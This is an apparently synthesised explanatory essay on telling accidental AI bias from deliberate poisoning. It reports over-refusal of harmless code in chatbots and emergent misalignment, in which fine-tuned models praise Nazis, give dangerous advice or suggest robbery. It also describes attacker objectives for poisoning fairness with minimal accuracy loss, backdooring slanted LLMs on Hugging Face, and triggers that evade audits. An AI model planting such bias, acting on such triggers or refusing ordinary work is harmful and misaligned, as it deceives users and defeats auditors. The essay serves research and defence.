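The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. As a measure of illness, the algorithm's scores therefore understated how sick Black patients were.

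To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally healthy. The Black share of the patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is a calculation about an ideal score, and no algorithm they trained came close to it. They built three, which differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the top 3% of patients under each:

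| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total costs** | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| **Avoidable costs** (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| **Active chronic conditions** | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but the group then accounted for somewhat less of the spending.

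The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together with the researchers, it then changed the target to a mixture of health and cost and left the rest of the method alone. The excess fell to 7,758:

1 − 7,758 ÷ 48,772 ≈ 84%

(Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* puts the reduction at 86%, which doesn't fit these counts.)

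This result could arise without anyone intending it. Race was not among the inputs. The programme existed partly to save money, so predicting cost made sense, and the whole industry did it. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A fairness check on the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. Doctors also did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

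The manufacturer's help with the correction also suggests an honest mistake. The industry-wide habit is better evidence, because a company that wanted the bias might also help correct it once researchers found it.

An investigator may not need such complete access. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity, which identified the distorted cost target from a sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data.

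### Triggers that nobody planted

The health score underestimated Black patients' health needs whatever else was in their files. Ordinary training can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a trigger, such as a certain word or object, is present. People may mistake this for an attack because they expect accidental bias to be constant, as it was in the health score.

The usual reason is a *spurious correlation*, a feature that happens to accompany an answer in the training data without being a reason for it. If many of the bank's past defaulters had applied through one comparison website, the model might learn to reject anyone whose application names that site. An outside tester who discovered this could easily mistake it for a backdoor.

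Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for such triggers in 56 models that they had downloaded from the internet and that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had poisoned. For each model, they searched for a fixed change that would push most inputs to a wrong answer, and counted it only if it was no larger than the triggers that attackers plant. They found 315 of these *natural backdoors*, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen wrong answer about 94% of the time. In a model that judged film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews. (The name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes may have something to do with it.)

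The triggers seem to come mainly from the data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three image classifiers, then tried them on classifiers with different designs that had been trained on the same pictures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. This suggests that if a suspicious trigger also works on other models with the same training data, it probably didn't come from a secret edit to one model's weights. It could still be deliberate, though, because poison in the shared data would produce the same result.

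Finding these triggers took a deliberate search, and few users would stumble on the exact patch, so the count of 315 is a poor measure of how often natural backdoors cause harm in ordinary use. It does show that a working trigger is weak evidence of tampering. Software that scans for planted backdoors also flags some natural ones.

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, use the same phrase for a more deliberate case. They searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections of photographs, for everyday objects that often appear next to other things, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. They then gave photographs containing one of these objects a single wrong label, so that a fifth of the training data was mislabelled. On Open Images, the resulting models gave the wrong label to 68% of test pictures containing that object, and their accuracy on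 other pictures was 72%. For models trained on the original labels, the figures were 0% and 79%.

The researchers deliberately made the backdoor by relabelling ordinary photographs. Their experiment is still sometimes useful to an investigator because it shows that a model can learn a trigger without anyone altering a pixel. A faulty script that mislabelled the same photographs would presumably have the same effect, although an error in a fifth of the data would be hard to overlook. The evidence would be a cluster of wrong labels on pictures that share an object.

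### Chatbots that react to the wrong cue

Developers assemble post-training data from many sets, such as one that teaches coding and another that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models learn incidental features of these sets along with the intended lesson. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the right answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a harmless piece of code, apparently because it contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

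The researchers found these failures with an automated search that keeps the features of the worst-performing prompts and combines them into new ones. In the search for unjustified refusals, all 75 final prompts worked on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but only 1% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these results don't show how often ordinary users run into one. The failures mostly persisted when the researchers rephrased the prompts, so they weren't accidents of wording.

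The examples are mostly comic, but the same mechanism could produce bias against a group. If the training examples about fraud used mainly Nigerian names, a model might become more likely to refuse Nigerian customers, even if everyone who worked on the data only wanted the model to refuse fraudsters. Murray and colleagues could trace failures to particular training examples in Tülu 3, an open model, because its developers published its data. With a closed model, only the developer can do this.

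A deliberate correction went wrong in a similar way in Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, users who asked it for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got some Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused the generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The system had also become more cautious than Google wanted and refused some harmless requests. Google wanted the tuning to vary the faces in a picture of, say, a group of doctors, but it also changed the pictures of soldiers, much as the edit to Grok about South Africa apparently spread further than its author meant.

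Political and social slants can depend on the topic in the same way. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, put 360 prompts on 12 sensitive topics to five language models, including GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek R1, and collected six answers to each. They looked for a model whose six answers all meant the same thing while other models disagreed:

suspicion = 0.5 × uniformity + 0.5 × disagreement with other models

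Uniformity is 1 when all six answers are equivalent, and disagreement is the share of the other models whose typical answer differs. Min and colleagues multiply the result by 100. They found anomalies in 9 of the 12 topics. GPT-4o scored 100 for portraying cautious approaches to climate change as undermining urgency, and Mistral-7B scored 92.5 for consistently praising Tesla's corporate governance.

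Min and colleagues call these findings "semantic backdoors". The term suggests an attacker, but their definition also covers accidents. A high score only shows that a model is consistent and unusual. A model that gave the right answer while the other four were wrong would also score 100. GPT-4o's view of climate policy could come from its training text, its raters or a decision by OpenAI. Comparing the models is more useful when all five share a slant, because that slant probably comes from text they have in common. All five models are old, so the scores are also weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026.

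### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an accident that looks even more like sabotage. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) using 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone could not be the cause.

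Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect as insecure code by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than absurd ones, which matters for accidents because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong advice. Afterwards, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned.

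These researchers wrote the bad data on purpose, and real training data would contain a few bad examples among many good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such a mix by training GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it had learned a trigger that nobody had written into the data. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

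The effect was stronger with code. When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 22.3% when the model was told to format its answers as Python code. Even a mixture with 5% insecure code left some misalignment of this kind.

This changes how to read two of the earlier results. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave such models up to 10,000 harmless examples, and the misalignment still came back when a prompt resembled the original coding data. They also found it in a GPT-4.1 model trained on the security-course version when the questions contained similar cues. The harmless framing therefore did not fully remove the effect, and a model can pass standard tests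 and still have an accidental trigger.

The leading explanation is that the model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning on narrow bad examples brings it out. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the pattern exists before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had no bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

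It is still unclear why a model would change its whole character to learn a narrow habit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules to get a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. A narrower solution may still exist, but the broad change may be easier to learn.

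Carelessly collected web text seems to be a weak cause of accidental misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written pages about villains and domination did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The greater danger is therefore probably in post-training, where developers use many machine-written examples. A faulty automatic grader could also cause misalignment, since Wang and colleagues produced it by rewarding wrong answers.

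These experiments are evidence that harmless-looking cues can trigger bad behaviour that nobody planned. Emergent misalignment is also one proposed explanation for DeepSeek's weaker code on politically sensitive requests. But none of the experiments measured whether a model treats one group worse than another, so the bank would need to test its own model before citing them to explain a gap between districts.

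An investigator who searches the training data for the bad behaviour itself may find nothing. The poisonous recipes, for example, contained no advice about fishing trips. It makes more sense to look for flawed examples that share a feature with the trigger, then retrain the model without them. If the behaviour disappears, those examples caused it. Dubiński and colleagues note that misaligned examples can get into training by accident or through data poisoning, so the investigator would still have to find out who put them there and why.

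## Can an attacker plant bias that looks accidental?

The rival lender would gain little by making the bank's loan model bad at everything, because the bank's engineers would notice and look for a fault. He would rather have a model that still predicts most loans correctly but rejects too many people from the district, because the bank could easily have built that model without any tampering.

Since 2020, researchers have designed data-poisoning attacks with this aim. In outline, the attacker solves this problem:

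Choose D_p to maximise Gap(θ\*)

subject to Accuracy(θ\*) ≥ Accuracy(θ₀) − τ and |D_p| ≤ ε|D_c|

where θ\* is the θ that minimises Loss(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

D_c is the bank's genuine (clean) records, and D_p is the records the attacker adds. Vertical bars denote the number of records, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker can add one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. θ is the model's weights. The bank would get θ₀ by training on the clean records alone, and it gets θ\* by training on both sets. Loss is the total error on the training records, so the last line describes ordinary training. Gap is a fairness measure, such as the demographic parity gap, and τ is the loss of accuracy the attacker will accept. Both the gap and the accuracy are measured on new applicants. Most published attacks apply the accuracy limit loosely, by giving accuracy some weight in the attacker's score or by checking afterwards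 that it did not fall too far.

The limit on accuracy is what makes the result look like ordinary bias. Suppose 500 of the bank's 10,000 applicants live in the district, and the poisoned model wrongly rejects 100 more of them:

Increase in the demographic parity gap = 100 ÷ 500 = 20 percentage points

Loss of accuracy = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1 percentage point

An engineer who tracks only overall accuracy would probably attribute a one-point drop to chance. If half of all applicants belonged to the targeted group, the same gap would lower overall accuracy by 10 points. The limit therefore gives an attacker a reason to target small groups, and models that nobody has tampered with often do badly on small groups too.

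### The first attacks

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, built one of the earliest attacks of this kind. They tested it on COMPAS, a much-studied dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, used to predict rearrest within two years. In one version, the attacker had full access to the training data and the model. In the other, the attacker had to develop the attack using similar data and a separate model. Both versions widened the gap between groups with a modest loss of accuracy. Without full access, though, the results became erratic once the share of poisoned records passed about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell far enough to reveal the attack.

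An ordinary attack that only tried to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) found the same on three datasets in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. A wide fairness gap in an otherwise accurate model is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of such an attack. It is more likely that an attacker intended the gap or that nobody attacked the model.

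Mehrabi and colleagues suggest two motives. An attacker might profit from skewed loan decisions, in which case he would choose a method that barely changes the model's accuracy. Or he might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. He would then want auditors to find the bias, as long as they blamed the agency.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, came closest to a strict limit on accuracy. Their attacker tries to make the model give wrong answers for one subgroup without affecting its answers for everyone else. The attacker can't see the victim's training data or weights, but has similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, adding 126 examples produced a 74% error rate in one subgroup and left accuracy elsewhere about the same. On a set of face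 photographs, adding 29 examples raised the error in one subgroup by 50%.

This attack needs no trigger, so members of the subgroup get wrong answers simply by applying. *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains that the attacker targets a kind of case instead of a list of individuals, so he doesn't need to know who the members will be. Jagielski and colleagues found some subgroups by clustering examples that a model represents similarly. Such a subgroup may not have a name, and an audit that compares men with women or one district with another could miss it. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some subgroups are much easier to harm than others, which helps an attacker who can choose his target.

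Jagielski and colleagues tested several existing defences and found that they had limits. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can protect models that judge each case by the most similar past cases. Roughly, if an attacker supplies most of the records about a small subgroup, such a model has few other records to judge that subgroup by.

### Poison made of genuine records

If the rival inserted false defaults, a check against the bank's paper files would probably expose him. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, studied an attacker who only chooses which real records go into the training data. At the bank, he could be a clerk who decides which old files to digitise and picks mostly defaults from the district. The check would miss him because every record would match its paper file. Chang and colleagues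 point out that such an attack resembles historical discrimination or selection bias, and they treat under-representation as a special case of it.

They tested the attack on COMPAS, adding one record for every ten clean ones. The table gives the largest percentage-point difference in error rates between Black and White defendants with the same true outcome. The "corrected" models include a step that equalises those error rates on the training data, either approximately or exactly.

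| Training data | Ordinary model | Corrected, approximately | Corrected, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean records only** | 21 | 6 | 7 |
| **Plus genuine records picked at random** | 19 | 11 | 13 |
| **Plus genuine records picked by the attacker** | 26 | 37 | 53 |

The corrected models had the smallest gaps between groups before the attack and the largest after it. A fairness correction requires the model to do equally well on small and large groups, which gives each record from a small group more influence. The attacker put most of his chosen records in the smallest subgroup, and the corrected models changed to fit them.

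If the bank's engineers assume that a gap is accidental and add a fairness correction without checking how the records were selected, they might widen the gap. Filtering the data first may not be enough, since *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) found that fair classifiers remained vulnerable to poisoning even with traditional defences.

A stealthy attacker would probably achieve less than the table suggests. Chang and colleagues let their attacker see the clean training data and know the type of model and the fairness rule. They also moved the hardest-to-predict records from the clean data into the pool the attacker chose from. The attacker's main goal was to wreck accuracy, and with two added records for every ten clean ones, the corrected models did little better than a model that always gives the same answer.

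### The "Adversarial Bias" experiments

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, returned to the goal of widening the gap while preserving accuracy. Their main results don't match their description of the attack, which they say needs only a small fraction of crafted records and leaves overall performance largely intact.

They used 800 German credit records, 1,500 records on drug use and 5,771 from COMPAS, and tried to make models treat men and women differently. They attacked four standard types of model:

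- naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence
- logistic regression, which adds up weighted features
- decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions
- k-nearest neighbours, which copies the answer from the most similar past cases

In Chan and Tong's attack, the attacker sees the whole training set and can add records but not alter existing ones. To make the outcome depend on gender, he copies real records and gives the copies false outcomes, using a stand-in model to choose the records that would do the most damage. He makes 100 candidate sets of these poisoned records and keeps the one with the best balance of unfairness and accuracy. Chan and Tong leave for future work the case where the stand-in differs from the victim's model, so the attacker apparently knows which type of model he is attacking.

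They varied the amount of poison up to one poisoned record for every clean one. Their main table uses that maximum, so half of the training data is poisoned. Each entry below gives the change in the demographic parity gap and then the change in accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive Bayes** | +27.3 / −41.0 | +77.6 / −40.5 | +77.6 / −41.9 |
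| **Logistic regression** | +78.2 / −23.5 | +78.7 / −24.4 | +76.8 / −28.1 |
| **Decision tree** | +63.7 / −21.5 | +57.5 / −20.5 | +77.5 / −30.6 |
| **K-nearest neighbours** | +15.2 / −18.5 | +67.2 / −24.9 | +11.4 / −4.4 |

Chan and Tong also measured the equalised odds gap, in their case between men and women with the same true outcome. The gap rose by 16 to 83 points and reached its maximum of 100% in four of the twelve combinations. Chang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between Black and White defendants.

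The attack produces unfair models, but few would pass for ordinary ones. Accuracy fell by at least 18 points in 11 of the 12 combinations. On the German credit data, a model that always predicted the most common outcome would be right about 70% of the time. A naive Bayes model that loses 41 points can't score above 59%, even if it started out perfect. A busy engineer might overlook only k-nearest neighbours on COMPAS, which lost 4.4 points of accuracy and gained a gap of 11.4.

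Extreme unfairness was bound to be noticeable on these datasets because it would make the model inaccurate. Chan and Tong prove that enough poisoned records of the right kind will make a naive Bayes model decide by gender alone. Based on their counts of men, women and outcomes, such a model would classify only 51% to 62% of the records correctly.

An older method from Mehrabi and colleagues raised the gap by 61 points for logistic regression on COMPAS and lowered accuracy by 13 points. Chan and Tong's attack raised the gap by 77 points and lowered accuracy by 28. They report that their attack also produced more unfairness with most smaller amounts of poisoned data. It is the stronger attack, but its larger loss of accuracy makes it easier to notice in this comparison. The 2020 experiments are better evidence that an attacker could plant a gap that looks accidental, as long as the gap is moderate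 or the targeted group is small.

### When the builder is the attacker

Most of these attackers have to get their records past a developer who wants a fair model. Solans and colleagues noted that the developer could be the attacker, for example by selecting the training data for a crime-prediction tool so that it disadvantages one group. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots. The attacker fine-tunes an existing open model to push his views on some subject and shares it on a site such as Hugging Face. The victims are the people who use it. Because he controls the training, he can slant every fine-tuning example.

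Das and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. A word trigger switches the slant on when a prompt contains particular words, such as "honestly" or "truck". A topic trigger switches it on whenever a user raises the subject itself. The subjects were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. The researchers varied the type of attack, the share of slanted examples and the direction of the slant across more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated how negative the answers were, and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The original Llama 2 scored 0.13.

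Negative slants were fairly easy to plant. The best method, Virtual Prompt Injection, uses topic triggers and averaged 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the researchers laid out the training examples. Word triggers averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers generally work better for negative bias, but Virtual Prompt Injection also used training answers from GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2, which wrote the answers for the other methods. Plain fine-tuning on slanted answers about a topic averaged 0.21, no better than the word triggers.

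The effect of plain fine-tuning depended heavily on how much of the data the builder controlled. Answers about OpenAI scored 0.14 when half of the examples were slanted, almost the same as the original model's, and 0.58 when all of them were slanted.

Positive slants had little measurable effect, with a best score of 0.10. Das and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was already positive about these subjects and that positive answers were harder for it to learn. The scale may also be part of the reason, because it measures only negativity. An answer with no criticism and one full of praise both score zero, so a model that started at 0.13 could not score much lower. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a builder would struggle to make a model flatter a politician or a company.

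Most of the slanted models still scored nearly as well as the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so a user who chose a model by its score would have no reason to suspect them.

### What the defences cost

Das and colleagues then tried two defences that can be used without knowing the trigger. CROW retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that backdoors cause abrupt jumps. CleanGen runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a far higher probability than the trusted one does. The table shows average negativity and then the average exam score for the negative slants. The original model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on the exam, where random guessing would score 0.25.

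| Attack | No defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Word triggers** | 0.17–0.22 / 0.43–0.44 | 0.14–0.19 / 0.38–0.40 | 0.13–0.14 / 0.45–0.46 |
| **Virtual Prompt Injection** | 0.37–0.48 / 0.46 | 0.39–0.44 / 0.33–0.40 | 0.13–0.14 / 0.46 |
| **Other topic triggers** | 0.21–0.29 / 0.36–0.43 | 0.12–0.16 / 0.29–0.32 | 0.13–0.14 / 0.46 |

CROW made the models worse at the exam and did little against Virtual Prompt Injection. In one version of that attack, negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67. Attempts to remove planted bias with CROW also sometimes created unintended bias. For example, one model that the researchers had trained to be positive about abortion went from 0.15 to 0.36.

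CleanGen brought the answers back to normal without lowering the exam scores, but it keeps two models in memory, which doubles the computing power it needs. It also had a clean earlier version, the original Llama 2, to use as its trusted model. If a company trains a slanted model from scratch, no clean earlier version exists, and another company's model may have learned the same slant from the same web text. CleanGen's success also doesn't show that anyone planted the bias, since it would pull an accidental difference towards the trusted model too.

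### Can a builder tamper with his own model?

The builder in Das and colleagues' study owns the fine-tuned model and decides how to train it. He is entitled to approve the change, so he hasn't tampered with the model, although they call him an adversary and his slant a backdoor, terms that suggest an intruder. His slant is developer-chosen, even if he hides it. The same training run would be tampering if an employee added the slanted examples without the company's knowledge.

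Users may not care much about this distinction, because they get the same slanted answers either way. Their complaint against the builder is that he deceived them, and it is stronger if he promised a neutral model or uploaded his version as an unaltered copy of Llama 2. Banerjee and Aarne's wider notion of integrity covers some of these cases because it also rules out secret changes. But they don't say from whom a change must be secret, so it is unclear whether their notion covers a company that tells all its engineers about a slant but none of its customers.

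The distinction matters to an investigator because a builder leaves different evidence. He doesn't need to break in, so the access logs would show staff doing approved work. He can also say he chose articles critical of a politician because they were well written. To contradict him, an investigator would need evidence of his intent, such as the instructions he gave for writing the examples.

### Is ideological bias the least worrying kind?

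Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic ideological bias below backdoors and secret loyalties (where a model schemes for an attacker without needing a trigger) because such bias is easy to detect. Tools for detecting it already exist, including an OpenAI benchmark and a US State Department test for Chinese Communist Party narratives.

A tester can usually detect a constant bias if he thinks to compare the affected groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), he needs about 95 applications from each group to detect the gap. If the rates are 60% and 58%, he needs about 9,500 from each, which automated testing makes practical.

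The argument is weaker for a bias that appears only when triggered. Das and colleagues planted topic triggers, which a test would reveal if it included the right topic. They also planted word triggers, which could make a model hostile to a politician only when a certain word appeared. An evaluator might ask a thousand ordinary questions about him and never use that word. Such a model has both an ideological bias and a backdoor, so it doesn't fit neatly into Banerjee and Aarne's ranking.

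Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge problems that they play down in their ranking. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, which makes it hard to trace a slant to particular examples or remove it without damaging the model. Post-training can suppress the obvious signs of a slant but leave subtler ones. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so a government's verdict that a model is biased may itself look partisan. They accept that the harm could be considerable if officials and citizens all relied on a model that quietly favoured the Chinese Communist Party.

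Their ranking also doesn't consider who caused the slant. If 100 banks' models all showed the same gap, 99 because of their lending history and one because of a rival's tampering, a good audit would find all 100 gaps but give no hint which bank was the victim. An attacker who keeps accuracy normal is trying to produce this situation. A state can also deny planting a slant far more easily than it can deny planting a secret trigger that is found in a drone. Ideological bias may therefore appeal to a cautious attacker even though evaluators can find it.

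How much this matters depends on who has found the bias. A government department choosing a chatbot can reject a biased one without knowing where the bias came from, and Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning works well for that purpose. The developer has to know the source, because an intruder who planted the bias and still has access can plant it again in the next model.

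## What do security research and fairness research assume about intent?

A security specialist and a fairness auditor would start from different assumptions about the bank's loan model. The security specialist imagines an opponent who wants the model to go wrong, knows how it works and adapts when the bank changes its defences. He guards against the worst this opponent could do. The auditor compares approval rates in the district with those elsewhere, and she counts any gap against the model, whoever caused it. She usually assumes that the bank wants a fair model and will give her honest data.

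*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the security view with a spam filter. A competitor floods a customer with spam that mentions a supplier's name, and the supplier's own emails start landing in the customer's spam folder. The paper's recommended precautions include limiting who can change the training data, monitoring the system and logging who did what. These would help a bank catch a rival that tampered with its data, but they would not correct bias that a model learned from the bank's own decades of short, expensive loans.

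Fairness researchers usually assume that a model which meets a fairness requirement on the available data will also be fair when people use it, according to Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*. This assumption fails if the data are wrong, whether because of past prejudice, honest mistakes or an attack.

### Random errors and malicious ones

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from examples, defines the contrast precisely. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, describe a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. She searches every traveller, but sometimes overlooks a stash or blames a traveller for contraband that someone else hid in his luggage. Each of her labels is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others.

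She can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest of her records. If a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers, its expected rate of disagreement is:

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the records. If η is below 0.5, every other rule disagrees more often. For example, if 30% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the records, and a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers disagrees with 34%. With enough records, the official can tell the two rules apart. At η = 0.5, all the rules disagree with the records equally often. The argument applies to a finite list of rules that includes the correct one, and searching the list may take an impractical amount of computing.

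Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let the errors take any form. With probability β, an example comes from an adversary who knows the correct rule and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and who has unlimited computing power. They proved that, for almost any learning problem, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε unless:

β < ε/(1 + ε)

For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Collecting more records does not raise it.

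The proof uses two possible worlds whose data an attacker can make identical. Suppose that in one world shopkeepers always repay and taxi drivers always default, and in the other the reverse is true. In each world, the reliable occupation makes up 10 of every 100 borrowers who repay, and the unreliable one makes up 10 of every 100 who default. For every 100 genuine repayments, the attacker adds 10 false ones by people in the unreliable occupation, and for every 100 genuine defaults, 10 false ones by people in the reliable occupation. False records then make up 10 in every 110, or 9.1% of the data. The bank sees the same data in both worlds, with as many repayments by shopkeepers as by taxi drivers. Whatever it decides about the two occupations, in at least one world it will misjudge 10% of the good borrowers or 10% of the bad ones.

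Errors can be "malicious" in this sense without anyone intending harm. Kearns and Li also had in mind faulty hardware and transmission equipment that garbles many records in a short burst. They studied the worst case because they did not want to assume that errors come in a convenient form. The theory distinguishes errors by whether they can depend on the content of the records. Loan officers who judged people from the district more harshly made errors that depended on the address, though none of them was attacking anything. Much unintended bias therefore counts as "malicious" in the theory, and the reassuring limit of one half does not apply to it.

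Even where that limit does apply, it protects only overall accuracy, not accuracy for a small group.

### Ten wrong labels

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 loan records, 100 belong to members of a minority, and the bank has marked 40 of those 100 people as qualified. An attacker who marks ten of the 40 as unqualified lowers the group's qualification rate from 40% to 30% by changing only 1% of the labels.

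Ten random mistakes would have almost no effect on the group:

10 × 100/1,000 = 1 minority record, on average

That one mistake is slightly more likely to help than to hurt, because 60 of the 100 people are marked as unqualified, so the expected rate is 40.2%. The chance that ten random mistakes would all fall on the 40 qualified people is about three in a million billion.

Kearns and Li's adversary is in between, because he can completely rewrite the records he gets, but those records are chosen at random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares him with a "nasty" adversary, who sees all the data and chooses which records to corrupt.

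| Ten errors out of 1,000 records | Expected qualified rate in the minority |
|---|---|
| **Random:** chance picks the records, and their labels flip | 40.2% |
| **Malicious:** chance picks the records, and the attacker rewrites them | 36.3% |
| **Nasty:** the attacker picks the records, and here only flips their labels | 30% |

In the malicious case, an average of nine of the ten records come from the majority. The attacker turns all ten into unqualified minority applicants, which leaves the minority group with an average of 39.6 qualified people out of 109.

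Blanc and colleagues found that the power to choose records makes little difference when an algorithm must work for every possible mix of cases. If an efficient algorithm can cope with malicious noise under that requirement, another efficient algorithm can cope with the same rate of nasty noise almost equally well. But if the algorithm only has to work for one fixed mix, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise can differ by any factor, given a standard assumption from cryptography. These results concern overall accuracy. The table shows that who picks the records matters a good deal for a small group's rate.

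An auditor could easily miss the drop from 40% to 30%. If last year's batch of 100 minority records had a rate of 40%, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. If she checks the paper files anyway and finds ten wrong labels, all marking qualified minority applicants as unqualified, she can rule out random mistakes. But she can't rule out a clerk who misread the same foreign certificate ten times, because his errors would be just as concentrated as the attacker's.

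### What an attacker can force on a fair-minded bank

Konstantinov and Lampert asked how much unfairness a malicious adversary can cause when the bank is trying to avoid it. The adversary controls each record with probability α, and knows the clean data, the true pattern behind them and the bank's learning method. The bank sees only the corrupted data, but it can use any method and as many records as it likes.

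Let P₀ be the minority's share of the population. They proved that in some situations the attacker can, with a probability of at least one half, make the bank choose a model that is as accurate as any available but has a larger demographic parity gap than another equally accurate model. The excess is at least:

α/(2P₀), up to a maximum of 1

For α = 1%, the guaranteed excess is 5 percentage points for a minority of 10% and 25 points for a minority of 2%. If the attacker is also willing to reduce accuracy by about 1 point, the guaranteed excess for the 10% minority rises only to 5.6 points, so he gives up little by staying hidden.

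For the equal opportunity gap, the relevant number is the share of the population that is both in the minority and qualified, P₁₀. With P₁₁ for the same share in the majority, the bound is:

α/(2(1 − α)P₁₀) × (1 − P₁₀/P₁₁), up to a maximum of 1 − P₁₀/P₁₁

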